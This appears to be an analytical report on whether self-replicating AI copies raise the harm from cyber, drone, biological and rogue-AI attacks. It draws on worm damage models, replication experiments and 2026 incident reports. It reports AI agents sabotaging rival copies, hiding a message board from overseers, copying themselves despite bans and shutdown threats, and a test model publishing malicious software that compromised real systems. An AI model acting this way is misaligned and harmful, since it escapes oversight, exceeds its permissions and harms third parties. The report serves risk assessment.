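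Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, so they show what is possible rather than what is usual. People still selected the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Automation let attackers handle more victims more quickly, but it did not by itself make each break-in worse. None of the break-ins killed anyone, so although they are evidence of how much of the attackers' labour can be automated, they don't show whether automation would cause more deaths.

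Agents might also find recruits for a group that still needs people. Yeo (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Recruit* that personal recruitment takes a lot of work. Muhammad Wanndy, a Malaysian member of Islamic State, attracted followers on Facebook and Telegram by talking to them informally and winning their trust. Yeo argues that agents could search for vulnerable people, approach them under invented identities and keep up a personal conversation with each. The formula for expected harm treats the number of human would-be attackers as fixed, but if this kind of recruitment worked, copying the agents would increase that number.

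Yeo reports no evidence so far that anyone has used chatbots to radicalise people in an organised way. In the known cases, such as that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who wanted to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, a chatbot reinforced beliefs the person already had.

Publishing a lot doesn't guarantee an audience, either. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write for them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response.

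Mass recruitment is also risky for the group. Suppose its agents approach 10,000 people, of whom one in 1,000 agrees to help and one in 100 reports the approach. The group gains ten recruits, and the police receive 100 reports.

### Whether copies work as a team

Copies of the same model do not always cooperate. In one experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 study, researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. They soon concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another. They locked rival accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another copy's work.

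The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, although some copies locked out their rivals first. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement.

The copies fought because they had incompatible instructions. A terrorist would presumably give every copy the same aim, so this is weak evidence that an attacker's copies would fight one another. But copies with the same overall aim can still have conflicting tasks. For example, two copies of a worm might both need the only GPU on a machine, and each might treat the other as an intruder.

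Copies with compatible tasks did better. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

The team therefore found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents, but about half of its discoveries were outside the areas those agents were told to search. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient, so cooperation improved the copies' choice of where to search more than it improved each copy's ability to find flaws.

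The copies had more trouble combining what they knew. Researchers gave four copies different facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, so that the group could find the best choice only by pooling them. Groups of Mythos 5 copies chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17–36% of the time. One copy with all the facts was nearly always right. For a decision like this, an attacker would do better to give one agent all the information than to divide it among several copies.

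Agents have also cooperated without being told to. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems used file names to create a hidden message board, where they shared attack methods. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

Anderson thinks cooperation helps more in real attacks than in the search for software flaws, because one agent can use another's discovery to decide what to look for. The Hugging Face case supports this, though nobody has measured how much less the agents would have achieved separately. It is therefore unsafe for defenders to count on copies getting in one another's way, especially as newer models cooperate better.

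### Operations that outlast an arrest

The police can usually stop a plot by arresting the people who run it, but an AI agent on a rented or stolen server might continue after the arrests. Anthropic's September report describes early steps toward this. One Chinese-speaking group had agents that searched for software flaws and collected documents while their owners were away. The agents also kept records of targets and stolen login details so that work could resume where it had stopped. A Russian espionage group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if they had, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

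In each case, people were still available to step in. After an arrest, nobody would approve the next stage, remove findings the AI had made up or pay the bills. Software can do part of this, as when the activist's tools switched automatically between stolen AI accounts. But nobody would correct the kind of errors that the espionage group's staff had to catch in 2025, so an operation that can run unattended for a weekend may still fail within a month.

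Extra copies are useful mainly as spares. If the police have a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that at least one of ten copies survives. But if the attacker's laptop contains a list of all ten servers, one seizure can lead the police to every copy. To avoid this, the attacker has to keep the servers, payments and passwords separate, which takes discipline that secretive groups often lack.

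A surviving copy could keep attacking computers or publishing threats, but it couldn't finish a half-built bomb unless it found another person to do it. Some groups might not want an attack that continues without them. A group with political demands has little to offer a government if it can't call off its own attacks, though this wouldn't matter to an apocalyptic cult.

### Growth on stolen computers

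Air and colleagues estimate that one machine costs $1 to $2 an hour, so renting 10,000 would cost $240,000 to $480,000 a day. Once the worm exists, stealing them costs almost nothing per copy. Of the four routes, only this one depends on copies that spread by themselves.

A population that doubles every two days grows from one copy to 10,000 in about 27 days, or slightly more than 13 doublings. The worm built by Guan and colleagues spread a little faster than that in its first week, but in a small network where every machine had a known weakness. Another 27 days at the same rate would produce 100 million copies, but the worm would probably run short of machines it could both break into and use long before then.

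A more realistic calculation includes a ceiling on usable machines and a rate at which defenders remove copies:

change in copies per day = b × N × (1 − N/K) − d × N

N is the current number of copies, and K is the number of usable machines. Each copy makes b new copies per day while free machines are plentiful, and d is the daily removal rate. If the number of copies doubles every two days and none are removed, b is about 0.35. The table uses that value and assumes 10,000 usable machines.

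| Removal rate per day | Average life of a copy | New copies each makes in its life, at first | Early growth | Eventual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | No limit | Doubles every 2 days | 10,000 |
| 10% | 10 days | 3.5 | Doubles every 2.8 days | About 7,100 |
| 30% | 3.3 days | 1.2 | Doubles every 15 days | About 1,300 |
| 40% | 2.5 days | 0.9 | Halves every 13 days | 0 |

The population grows only if the average copy produces more than one successor before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists apply the same test to infectious diseases. Small changes matter a lot near this threshold. For example, raising the removal rate from 30% to 40% a day can turn slow growth into extinction, even though defenders still miss most copies on any given day.

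Removal can also speed up suddenly, because a security company that learns to recognise one copy may be able to find the rest. But patching a single flaw won't stop an AI worm. Its large model files can help defenders detect it now, but in Goldman's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026), the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly warns that these files will become harder to spot as models get smaller.

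Criminals already have an easier way to get free computing. Anthropic describes attackers who steal API keys, the codes that let software use a company's AI model and charge the key's owner. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the activity appeared to come from the victims. Stolen keys give an attacker many copies of a strong model without moving any weights, but the AI company can cut them all off. No company could do that to a worm that carries its own model, though such a worm is much harder to build.

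The number of copies is also a poor measure of harm, because extra copies help some attacks more than others. A worm that destroys data does damage on every machine it reaches. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that wider access to elite hacking tools could add billions of dollars a year to the damage from such worms. But an attacker who lacks a physical ingredient may gain no more from 10,000 stolen computers than from ten.

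### When extra copies give the attacker away

More activity creates more evidence. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt after another, each with a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of exposing the whole operation. The chance of succeeding before exposure is only about 17%, compared with 63% for 100 attempts with no risk of exposure. Nearly all of that 17% comes from the first 50 attempts, because by then somebody has probably discovered the operation.

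Launching all 100 attempts at the same moment brings the chance back to 63%, because exposing one comes too late to stop the others. This is an advantage of many copies over one persistent agent, and Anderson makes a similar point about attackers acting before defenders can respond. Simultaneous launch only works for attacks that software can finish quickly. The 2025 espionage campaign lasted long enough for Anthropic to notice it, and Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts.

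Copying multiplies harm most when software can do the whole job against many different targets, can tell at once which attempts have worked, and can finish before defenders react. Attacks on large numbers of poorly protected computers come closest to meeting these conditions. Copying adds little when a plot is waiting for materials, physical work or human checking, because the first few copies provide nearly all the benefit. In such a plot, extra copies that contact strangers, scan networks or move large files mostly give investigators more chances to notice it.

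## What copies can add in cyber, drone and biological attacks

An extra copy of an AI system adds an extra unit of harm only when an attack needs little besides software. Cyberattacks come closest. A drone attack needs another aircraft for each additional strike. A biological attack needs laboratory work that software can't do by itself, and if the disease is contagious, it then spreads without AI.

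### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two computer worms that spread in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, were probably the costliest ever released, and neither contained any AI. WannaCry, which North Korea apparently used to raise money, infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours and encrypted their files. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread to other countries, infected about 670,000.

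In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, John Halstead and Luca Righetti of GovAI estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both figures are rough. The NotPetya figure is based mainly on an academic study of losses at affected companies and their trading partners. A less reliable calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim, gives $2.6 billion.

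Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry stopped encrypting files if a certain web address existed, and a researcher registered that address. NotPetya's makers designed it to hit Ukraine. Both worms also used a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, so many computers were safe. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

However, the harm from a worm grows more slowly than the number of infections. The insurance market Lloyd's has modelled an extreme worm that would cost $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti infer that it would infect about 73 million computers. That is about 110 times as many as NotPetya infected, but the damage would be only about 19 times as great. The average cost per computer would be about $2,600, compared with roughly $15,000 for NotPetya.

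The different methods behind the two figures may explain part of this gap, but there are good reasons to expect later infections to do less harm than earlier ones. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest does less further harm. Technicians can also use the same repair on many machines. Each extra infection still does some harm.

### How much AI could add to the damage from worms

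Halstead and Righetti asked how much the yearly damage would rise if AI let many more people build worms like these. They considered only ordinary worms, whose code cannot adapt after release. In their scenario, AI helps a person write the worm, and the worm then copies itself without AI.

The hardest part of the work is obtaining an "elite exploit", which is code that uses a flaw in software on more than 10 million computers, gives the attacker a high level of control, and works without the victim clicking on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked those exploits in April 2017, and both worms appeared within three months.

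Many people might use such an exploit if they had one. Before 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of computers. Better security then made this too difficult for them. Of the 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, about a quarter may have come from people who wanted widespread destruction. Halstead and Righetti know of no terrorist group that has released a major data-destroying worm, but they think some might if they could.

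Their model has a simple form:

expected damage per year = chance of at least one major attack × damage per attack

The model has five classes of attackers, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The chance p that a class attacks is the chance that its members are able to, multiplied by the chance that at least one is willing. The chance of at least one attack is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) across the five classes. The model covers only the first major attack in a year, because that attack might prompt better security or encourage imitators.

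In an invented example with two classes, one has a 5% chance of attacking and the other 10%, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. With damage of $10 billion per attack, the expected damage is $1.45 billion a year. If AI raises the first class's chance to 40%, the total chance becomes 46% and the expected damage $4.6 billion, of which AI accounts for $3.15 billion.

Halstead and Righetti estimated that AI would raise the expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1–10 billion a year if it enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to write an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. They also assumed that the AI model is open-weight and has no safeguards, and that defenders gain nothing from it.

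They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters for direct estimates for 2026. The table gives the median answers. The 2026 probabilities without the new ability were calculated from the reported increases.

| Estimate for 2026 | Without the new AI ability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion | About 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters: chance of such a worm | About 5% | 15% |
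| Experts: expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters: expected damage from all such worms | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The dollar amounts are probably too high. Data-destroying worms caused an average of about $1 billion of damage a year between 2009 and 2025, and Halstead and Righetti find the survey's starting figures implausible. The proportional increase is more useful. If AI multiplies the historical average by three to five, it adds a few billion dollars of damage a year, which agrees with the lower part of their model's range.

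Even that is uncertain. Only eight experts took part in the first round of the survey and four in the second, and the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to reach. The experts disagreed most about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level groups are. The researchers set the damage per attack themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion.

AI can also help developers write patches faster, but people still have to install them. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect attackers to gain most in the first weeks or months after a more capable model comes out. Later, defenders may benefit more, because developers can use AI to find flaws before they release new software.

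The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level of ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative.

In this scenario, extra AI copies matter most before the attack, when they can look for exploits in parallel. The attacker needs only one exploit that works. Once released, an ordinary worm spreads without the AI copies. An adaptive AI worm, like the one Guan and colleagues tested in a laboratory, might keep spreading after defenders patch the original flaw. The GovAI estimates exclude such worms, so they may understate the damage AI could eventually do.

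### How well AI attacks defended networks

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the most demanding public test of AI hacking so far. AISI built a simulated network for a fictional research company, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help.

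GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, attacks on 1,000 networks of the same difficulty would cost $168,000. If each network belonged to a different organisation, each success would harm a new victim, which is why copying matters so much in cyberattacks.

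The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection software, but no security staff or AI system responded to alerts. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the computers lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services from the start.

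The task was also narrow. The models had to obtain an administrator's login secret, but they did not have to destroy data, stay hidden or copy themselves. However, Zorz notes that a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The test is strong evidence that AI can find its own way through a fairly secure network, but it gives little indication of how much damage would follow.

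Finding the most valuable flaws may still be harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category. Irregular calls that category "Elite", though it does not match GovAI's definition of an elite exploit.

Attackers who want to run their own copies also need open-weight models. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability. It later measured a narrower gap, but cautioned that open-weight models might take longer to match the best models' most recent jumps.

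Outside the laboratory, AI has so far mostly increased the number of familiar attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers often use cheap open-weight models, but none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. The NCSC similarly judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is making attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

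### Whether cyberattacks kill people

Cyberattacks have caused few identifiable deaths. WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England, but a 2019 study by Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths, though they considered deaths a crude measure of harm to patients. In 2025, a London hospital trust said that a delayed blood test during a 2024 ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

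Statistical studies can find deaths that nobody could trace individually to an attack. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), the health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly covers older people, so the full toll was probably higher. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage without any clearly established deaths, so a large economic loss is a poor guide to the number of people killed.

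Most of these attackers wanted money or political advantage, and the deaths were side effects. A terrorist would choose targets differently. To kill many people, an attack would have to interrupt something they need to stay alive, such as electricity, clean water or emergency care, for longer than backup supplies last. A wider interruption would do more harm because neighbouring hospitals or power companies could not easily help.

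Attacks on infrastructure have not yet met all these conditions. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours. A winter storm in Texas in February 2021 left millions of people without power in freezing weather, many for days. The state counted 246 deaths, mostly from the cold. A cyberattack that caused an outage of that length at a bad time could plausibly kill hundreds of people.

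Causing such a long outage is difficult, and copying helps less with it than with stealing or destroying data. Equipment varies from one power station or water plant to the next, so an attack that works at one may need new preparation at another. Halstead and Righetti cite a former CIA director's estimate that the operation that included Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, cost $1–2 billion. They left physical damage out of their model partly because it seems hard to cause.

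AI may reduce how much an attacker has to prepare. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten tries, which no earlier model had managed. If agents can learn each plant's systems on their own, extra copies could attack many plants at once. But success in a simulation does not show that an agent could damage real equipment or prevent operators from restoring service by hand.

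In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) expect governments to build autonomous hacking agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening mass civilian deaths gives a state power over its enemies. Some states might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed their leadership.

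Such an agent could escape control, or somebody could leak it. Dubber and Lazar cite the Shadow Brokers leak as evidence that advanced government tools can quickly reach criminals and extremists. They argue that AI can already carry out nearly every stage of a cyberattack, but is weakest at making independent decisions in the final stage. When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

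They give good reasons why states would want such weapons and why the weapons might spread, but their case on deaths is weaker. Their main examples of damage are WannaCry and NotPetya, and they do not estimate how many people an attack on infrastructure would kill. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC also warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could be serious without causing mass casualties.

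### Drones and the argument about scalable weapons

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for years that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because they are scalable. To kill many more people with rifles, an attacker usually needs many more gunmen, and remotely piloted drones normally need one pilot each. If drones can find and attack people by themselves, one person can launch as many as he can obtain. In *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell helped to make in 2017, swarms of tiny drones kill chosen victims.

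Russell is right that autonomy removes the need for pilots. This would be a major change for a terrorist group, because every pilot is another person to recruit, train and trust. An autonomous drone can also continue when jamming cuts its radio link. The AI is usually a small guidance program on the aircraft, much simpler than the language models in the replication tests. Anyone who has the program can install it on another drone at almost no cost.

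An attacker can copy software for free but must pay about the same amount for each additional drone. If an armed drone costs $1,000 and weighs 2 kilograms, a thousand of them would cost $1 million and weigh 2 tonnes. The attacker would have to buy, arm, store and transport them without anyone noticing, and each purchase or delivery gives the police another chance to discover the plot.

Dubber and Lazar argue that an autonomous weapon can do only limited damage even if people lose control of it, because it still depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They consider cyber agents more dangerous for this reason.

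Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 shows how much work a large drone attack takes. Ukraine's security service hid drones in lorries and launched them deep inside Russia. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and took more than 18 months to prepare. Better autonomy could have replaced many of the operators, but people would still have had to smuggle the drones and drive the lorries. A terrorist group would have to do this without a state's money and intelligence service.

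Non-state groups already use armed drones, mostly in war zones. Islamic State dropped small explosives from commercial drones during the battle of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. According to Russia's defence ministry, 13 improvised drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Yemen's Houthis have used much more powerful drones, but with Iranian support. In October 2023, a drone attack on a military graduation ceremony in Homs killed at least 89 people, according to the Syrian government. No group claimed responsibility.

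The Homs attack shows that drones can cause mass casualties without a huge swarm if they reach a dense crowd. Evidence of autonomy in terrorist attacks is much weaker. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces of Libya's recognised government had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, but the investigators did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed people on its own. The best-known attacks by non-state groups relied on pilots or on routes set in advance.

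Autonomy therefore looks most useful to a group that has drones but too few trained pilots. Better software might help more of the group's drones reach their targets, but it can't supply more drones.

### What many copies add to a biological attack

One good AI adviser might help someone make a biological weapon, although trials of such help have had mixed results. More copies would help only if there were more thinking to do than one adviser could finish. The copies could read research, compare designs and diagnose failed experiments in parallel, but they would then have to wait for a person to do the laboratory work.

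Suppose 100 copies each propose one design a day, and a small secret laboratory can test two designs a week. After a week there are 700 designs and two test results. The copies could try to pick the best designs, but since they share many mistakes, they may all prefer the same bad one.

Automated laboratories could change this. If machines could test 100 designs a day, the 100 copies would no longer have to wait, and they could use the results to choose the next designs. Outside companies could have a similar effect by doing work that the attacker lacks the skill to do. Extra copies can write more orders, but each order gives the companies another chance to notice a suspicious customer.

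Copies could also advise many would-be attackers at once, but this does not require self-replication, since a commercial chatbot already serves millions of people. The number of people who want to start an epidemic would still limit the effect.

Once a contagious disease is spreading, the death toll depends on the disease and on how people respond, and the number of AI copies hardly matters. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection, whether the attacker used one AI system or a thousand. Chemical weapons and biological agents that don't spread between people are more like drones, because harming more people generally requires more material.

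Even a small contribution from extra copies could matter, because an epidemic could kill so many people. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, capable AI coaches bring expected deaths to 14,000 a year. If extra copies raised the chance of an epidemic by another tenth, expected deaths would rise by about 1,400 a year. The one-tenth figure is invented, and the model's inputs are very uncertain. But copying could add more expected deaths through biological attacks than through cyberattacks, even though copies would do far less of the work in a biological attack.

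### How the attacks compare

Attacks on infrastructure have a separate row below because they could kill many more people than a worm that destroys data, and because they are harder to repeat.

| Attack | What copies at little cost | What does not | Likely scale of harm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm that destroys data | The worm, and AI agents that search for flaws | Elite exploits and vulnerable computers | Billions of dollars, perhaps $100 billion or more in an extreme case, with few deaths | Strong for ordinary worms, moderate for AI's help in making them, and limited to laboratories for AI worms |
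| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Attempts to break in | Preparation for each plant, and the ability to keep services down | Usually hours of disruption, but possibly hundreds of deaths in a long outage | Moderate for access and weak for mass deaths |
| Drones | Guidance and planning software | Aircraft, explosives and transport | Up to dozens of deaths in most plausible attacks, and more with a large supply of drones | Strong for piloted drones and weak for autonomous swarms in terrorist hands |
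| Contagious disease | Planning, design and troubleshooting | Laboratory work, materials and people | Usually none because the attempt fails, but possibly millions of deaths | Mixed for help from one AI system and very weak for any added effect of copies |

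## Replicating AI that no human controls

In the cyber, drone and biological attacks compared so far, a person decides to attack and uses AI as a tool. The rogue version of the scenario has no such person. An AI system runs on computers that nobody supervises and copies itself, and some of the copies kill people or help others kill.

### The argument in five premises

1. An AI system escapes from its developer, or somebody releases it.
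2. The system acts to keep itself running.
3. It obtains money and computers without human help.
4. Its copies multiply faster than people remove them.
5. Some copies cause mass harm, or sell help to people who want to cause it.

It is easy to set an AI running with no human in control, because anyone can download an open-weight model and instruct it to fend for itself. This could also happen through carelessness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of copies that keep running after an organisation believes it has switched them off. The copies can still be traced to the organisation, but nobody there oversees them. Once they have spread across many owners' systems, no single authority can order all of them shut down.

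The second premise usually rests on an idea called instrumental convergence. As Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an agent that pursues almost any goal hard enough will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these things help with nearly every goal. For instance, an agent told to sign up as many customers as possible has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't sign anyone up after that. The argument assumes that the agent plans far ahead and puts its goal above the wishes of the people in charge, but not that it fears death. Only experiments can show whether real systems plan and prioritize this way.

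Whether the third and fourth premises hold depends on the skills that replication tests measure and on how quickly defenders remove copies. The fifth is hard to support because a system that only needs to keep running has no obvious reason to kill strangers, and an attack that killed thousands would lead governments to search for it. Unless the system did the harm by accident, somebody would have to give it a destructive aim or pay for its help.

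### Whether this would be terrorism

If an AI system poisons a city's water on the orders of a man with a political grievance, the attack is terrorism under the Global Terrorism Database's definition, even if he has since lost control of the system. If someone gives a similar order just to see what happens, the deaths would be closer to reckless killing, because that person has no political, economic, religious or social goal. If a rogue system sells hacking services to a jihadist group, the group is the terrorist and the system is its supplier.

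A system that threatens to cut off a hospital's power unless officials leave its servers alone is harder to classify. The threat is coercive, but staying switched on is not clearly a goal of any of those kinds, and it is doubtful whether software counts as an actor.

The word "terrorism" matters because much of counterterrorism targets people. Police recruit informers, and the prospect of prison deters some plotters. Neither method works on a system with no human members, although investigators can still go after its servers, money and customers. "Mass harm by uncontrolled AI" is clumsier but more accurate when nobody involved has a terrorist's aims.

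### The Rogue Replication Timeline

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* presents the argument as a story with dates and numbers. It branches off in mid-2026 from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the research group AI Futures Project, and describes a more chaotic future.

In the story, developers in early 2026 build the first AI able to copy itself across cloud computers without human control. About six months later, somebody releases an open model capable enough to do the same. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others send copies out on missions with a little cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. Of these, 70% earn money, 20% wage cyberwarfare and started with a state's resources, and 7% have miscellaneous goals. The remaining 3%, or about 3,000 copies, are destructive.

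Malicious people create some destructive copies. Curious people create others by telling an AI to end humanity, as somebody did with an agent called ChaosGPT. A few copies retrain themselves to get around their ethical limits and accidentally pick up harmful tendencies. The destructive copies contact terrorist groups but can't yet help much with weapons of mass destruction. They also attack power grids and water plants. Most of the attacks fail, but the copies succeed more often against poorly defended targets that human attackers usually ignore, such as disaster relief.

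In the scenario, China steals a much stronger American model, Agent-2, in 2027, and both countries let copies of it operate on their own. Some copies rent computers from a cloud company, where an insider extracts the weights and sells access to them. A terrorist organisation then uses a small cluster of copies to develop a biological weapon, which takes months because its laboratory equipment is poor. In August 2027 an engineered pandemic breaks out, which may have come from the terrorists or from careless research.

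By then the story has 1.7 million rogue copies, but they do almost nothing for the biological plot. The terrorists need a few copies of a strong model without safeguards, which they get through a leak. Uncontrolled agents make the leak more likely because they copy valuable weights onto computers that their makers don't own.

Only the predictions for 2026 can be checked so far.

| Prediction for 2026 | Situation in early December 2026 |
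|---|---|
| An AI can copy itself across the cloud without human control by early 2026 | Partly right. In an experiment published in May, an open-weight model copied itself across machines that researchers had prepared |
| An open release starts a wave of rogue AIs in mid-2026 | No publicly confirmed case |
| About 100,000 copies are running by November | None confirmed |
| Rogue AIs hack about as well as human professionals | The best closed models probably can, but there are no confirmed rogue AIs to compare |
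| Destructive copies contact terrorists and attack infrastructure | No known case |

The timeline was therefore roughly right about capability but apparently wrong about the number of uncontrolled copies. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) examines ways to detect AI outside human control and notes that nobody had confirmed a real incident. A handful of copies could be running unnoticed, but it is much less plausible that 100,000 are, with most earning money and some attacking power stations.

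One explanation is that open-weight models are not yet good enough. In July, AISI found that two recent ones matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, so the predicted wave might only be delayed. Another is that few people want to release an agent they can't recall. Money-makers are the largest group in the timeline, but a criminal can make money more safely by keeping control of his agents, as the criminals in Anthropic's reports did. If the second explanation is right, better models alone won't produce the predicted numbers.

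The timeline is meant to start a debate, and its percentages are not measurements. A companion post, *what if agent 4 breaks out*, compares several such stories but explicitly does not try to judge which is most plausible.

### Whether models try to copy themselves

In December 2025, AISI reported that there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, even though they had become much better at its replication tests. But Air and colleagues write that leading agents have already attempted to copy themselves or their weights in controlled evaluations. Both statements can be true if the agents made these attempts because researchers had set up a situation that gave them a reason to.

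In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models in two situations of this kind. The models ran as agents on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a program that can add and remove copies of a service across many machines. In the first situation, the agent had to keep its own service healthy while requests piled up. In the second, it had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept closing copies of it. The instructions never mentioned replication. Each model had ten tries at each situation.

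More than half of the models made more copies of themselves than the task required, which Zhang and colleagues call a tendency towards "uncontrolled" replication. Making enough copies counted as success. In the first setting, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both copied themselves in all ten runs, but Claude made 20 copies in total and never exceeded the requirement, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded it every time.

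This is weak evidence of a drive to survive. A human administrator would also add copies of an overloaded service, and in the second setting the agents' stated "primary mission" was to keep the service available. The closed models ran on their developers' computers throughout, so the new copies of those agents did not contain the weights and would all have stopped if the developer had cut off access.

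Two variations come closer to testing propensity. When the researchers forbade the agent to use any of the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20% of runs, down from 90%. When they also told it that failure would lead to its shutdown, the figure rose to 30%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a worrying sign that self-preservation can override constraints, but with ten runs per condition, the rise is one extra run. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, disobeyed more clearly, copying itself in 90% of runs despite the ban, with or without the shutdown threat.

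*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), from the same Shanghai laboratory, describes the termination test again. It used identical instructions and reports nearly identical results, so it is not independent confirmation. To pass, an agent had to set up a separate service that the automatic process would not close. Fourteen of the 21 models never did. The most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70% of runs.

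Many of the failures look like poor administration. One Qwen model kept adding copies to the service that was closing down, although the falling number of copies was visible to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once built a working replacement, detected that the old service was still shrinking, and built a second replacement it didn't need. Runaway copying like this could waste a lot of computing power, but an agent that can't detect when it has escaped would be bad at evading capture.

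Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two available studies of replication had conflicting results. The ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not probabilities, and cover only systems available up to mid-2025. Better evidence may be hard to get, since the most realistic test would be to release a replicating agent and observe it.

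### The test incidents of 2026

Accidents have supplied some of the realism that planned experiments lack. In 2026, several models attacked real organisations while trying to complete cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic has disclosed four such incidents, all in tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In each, Claude had to find a secret on a target machine in a fictional scenario, and individual runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

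In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried payment credentials to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

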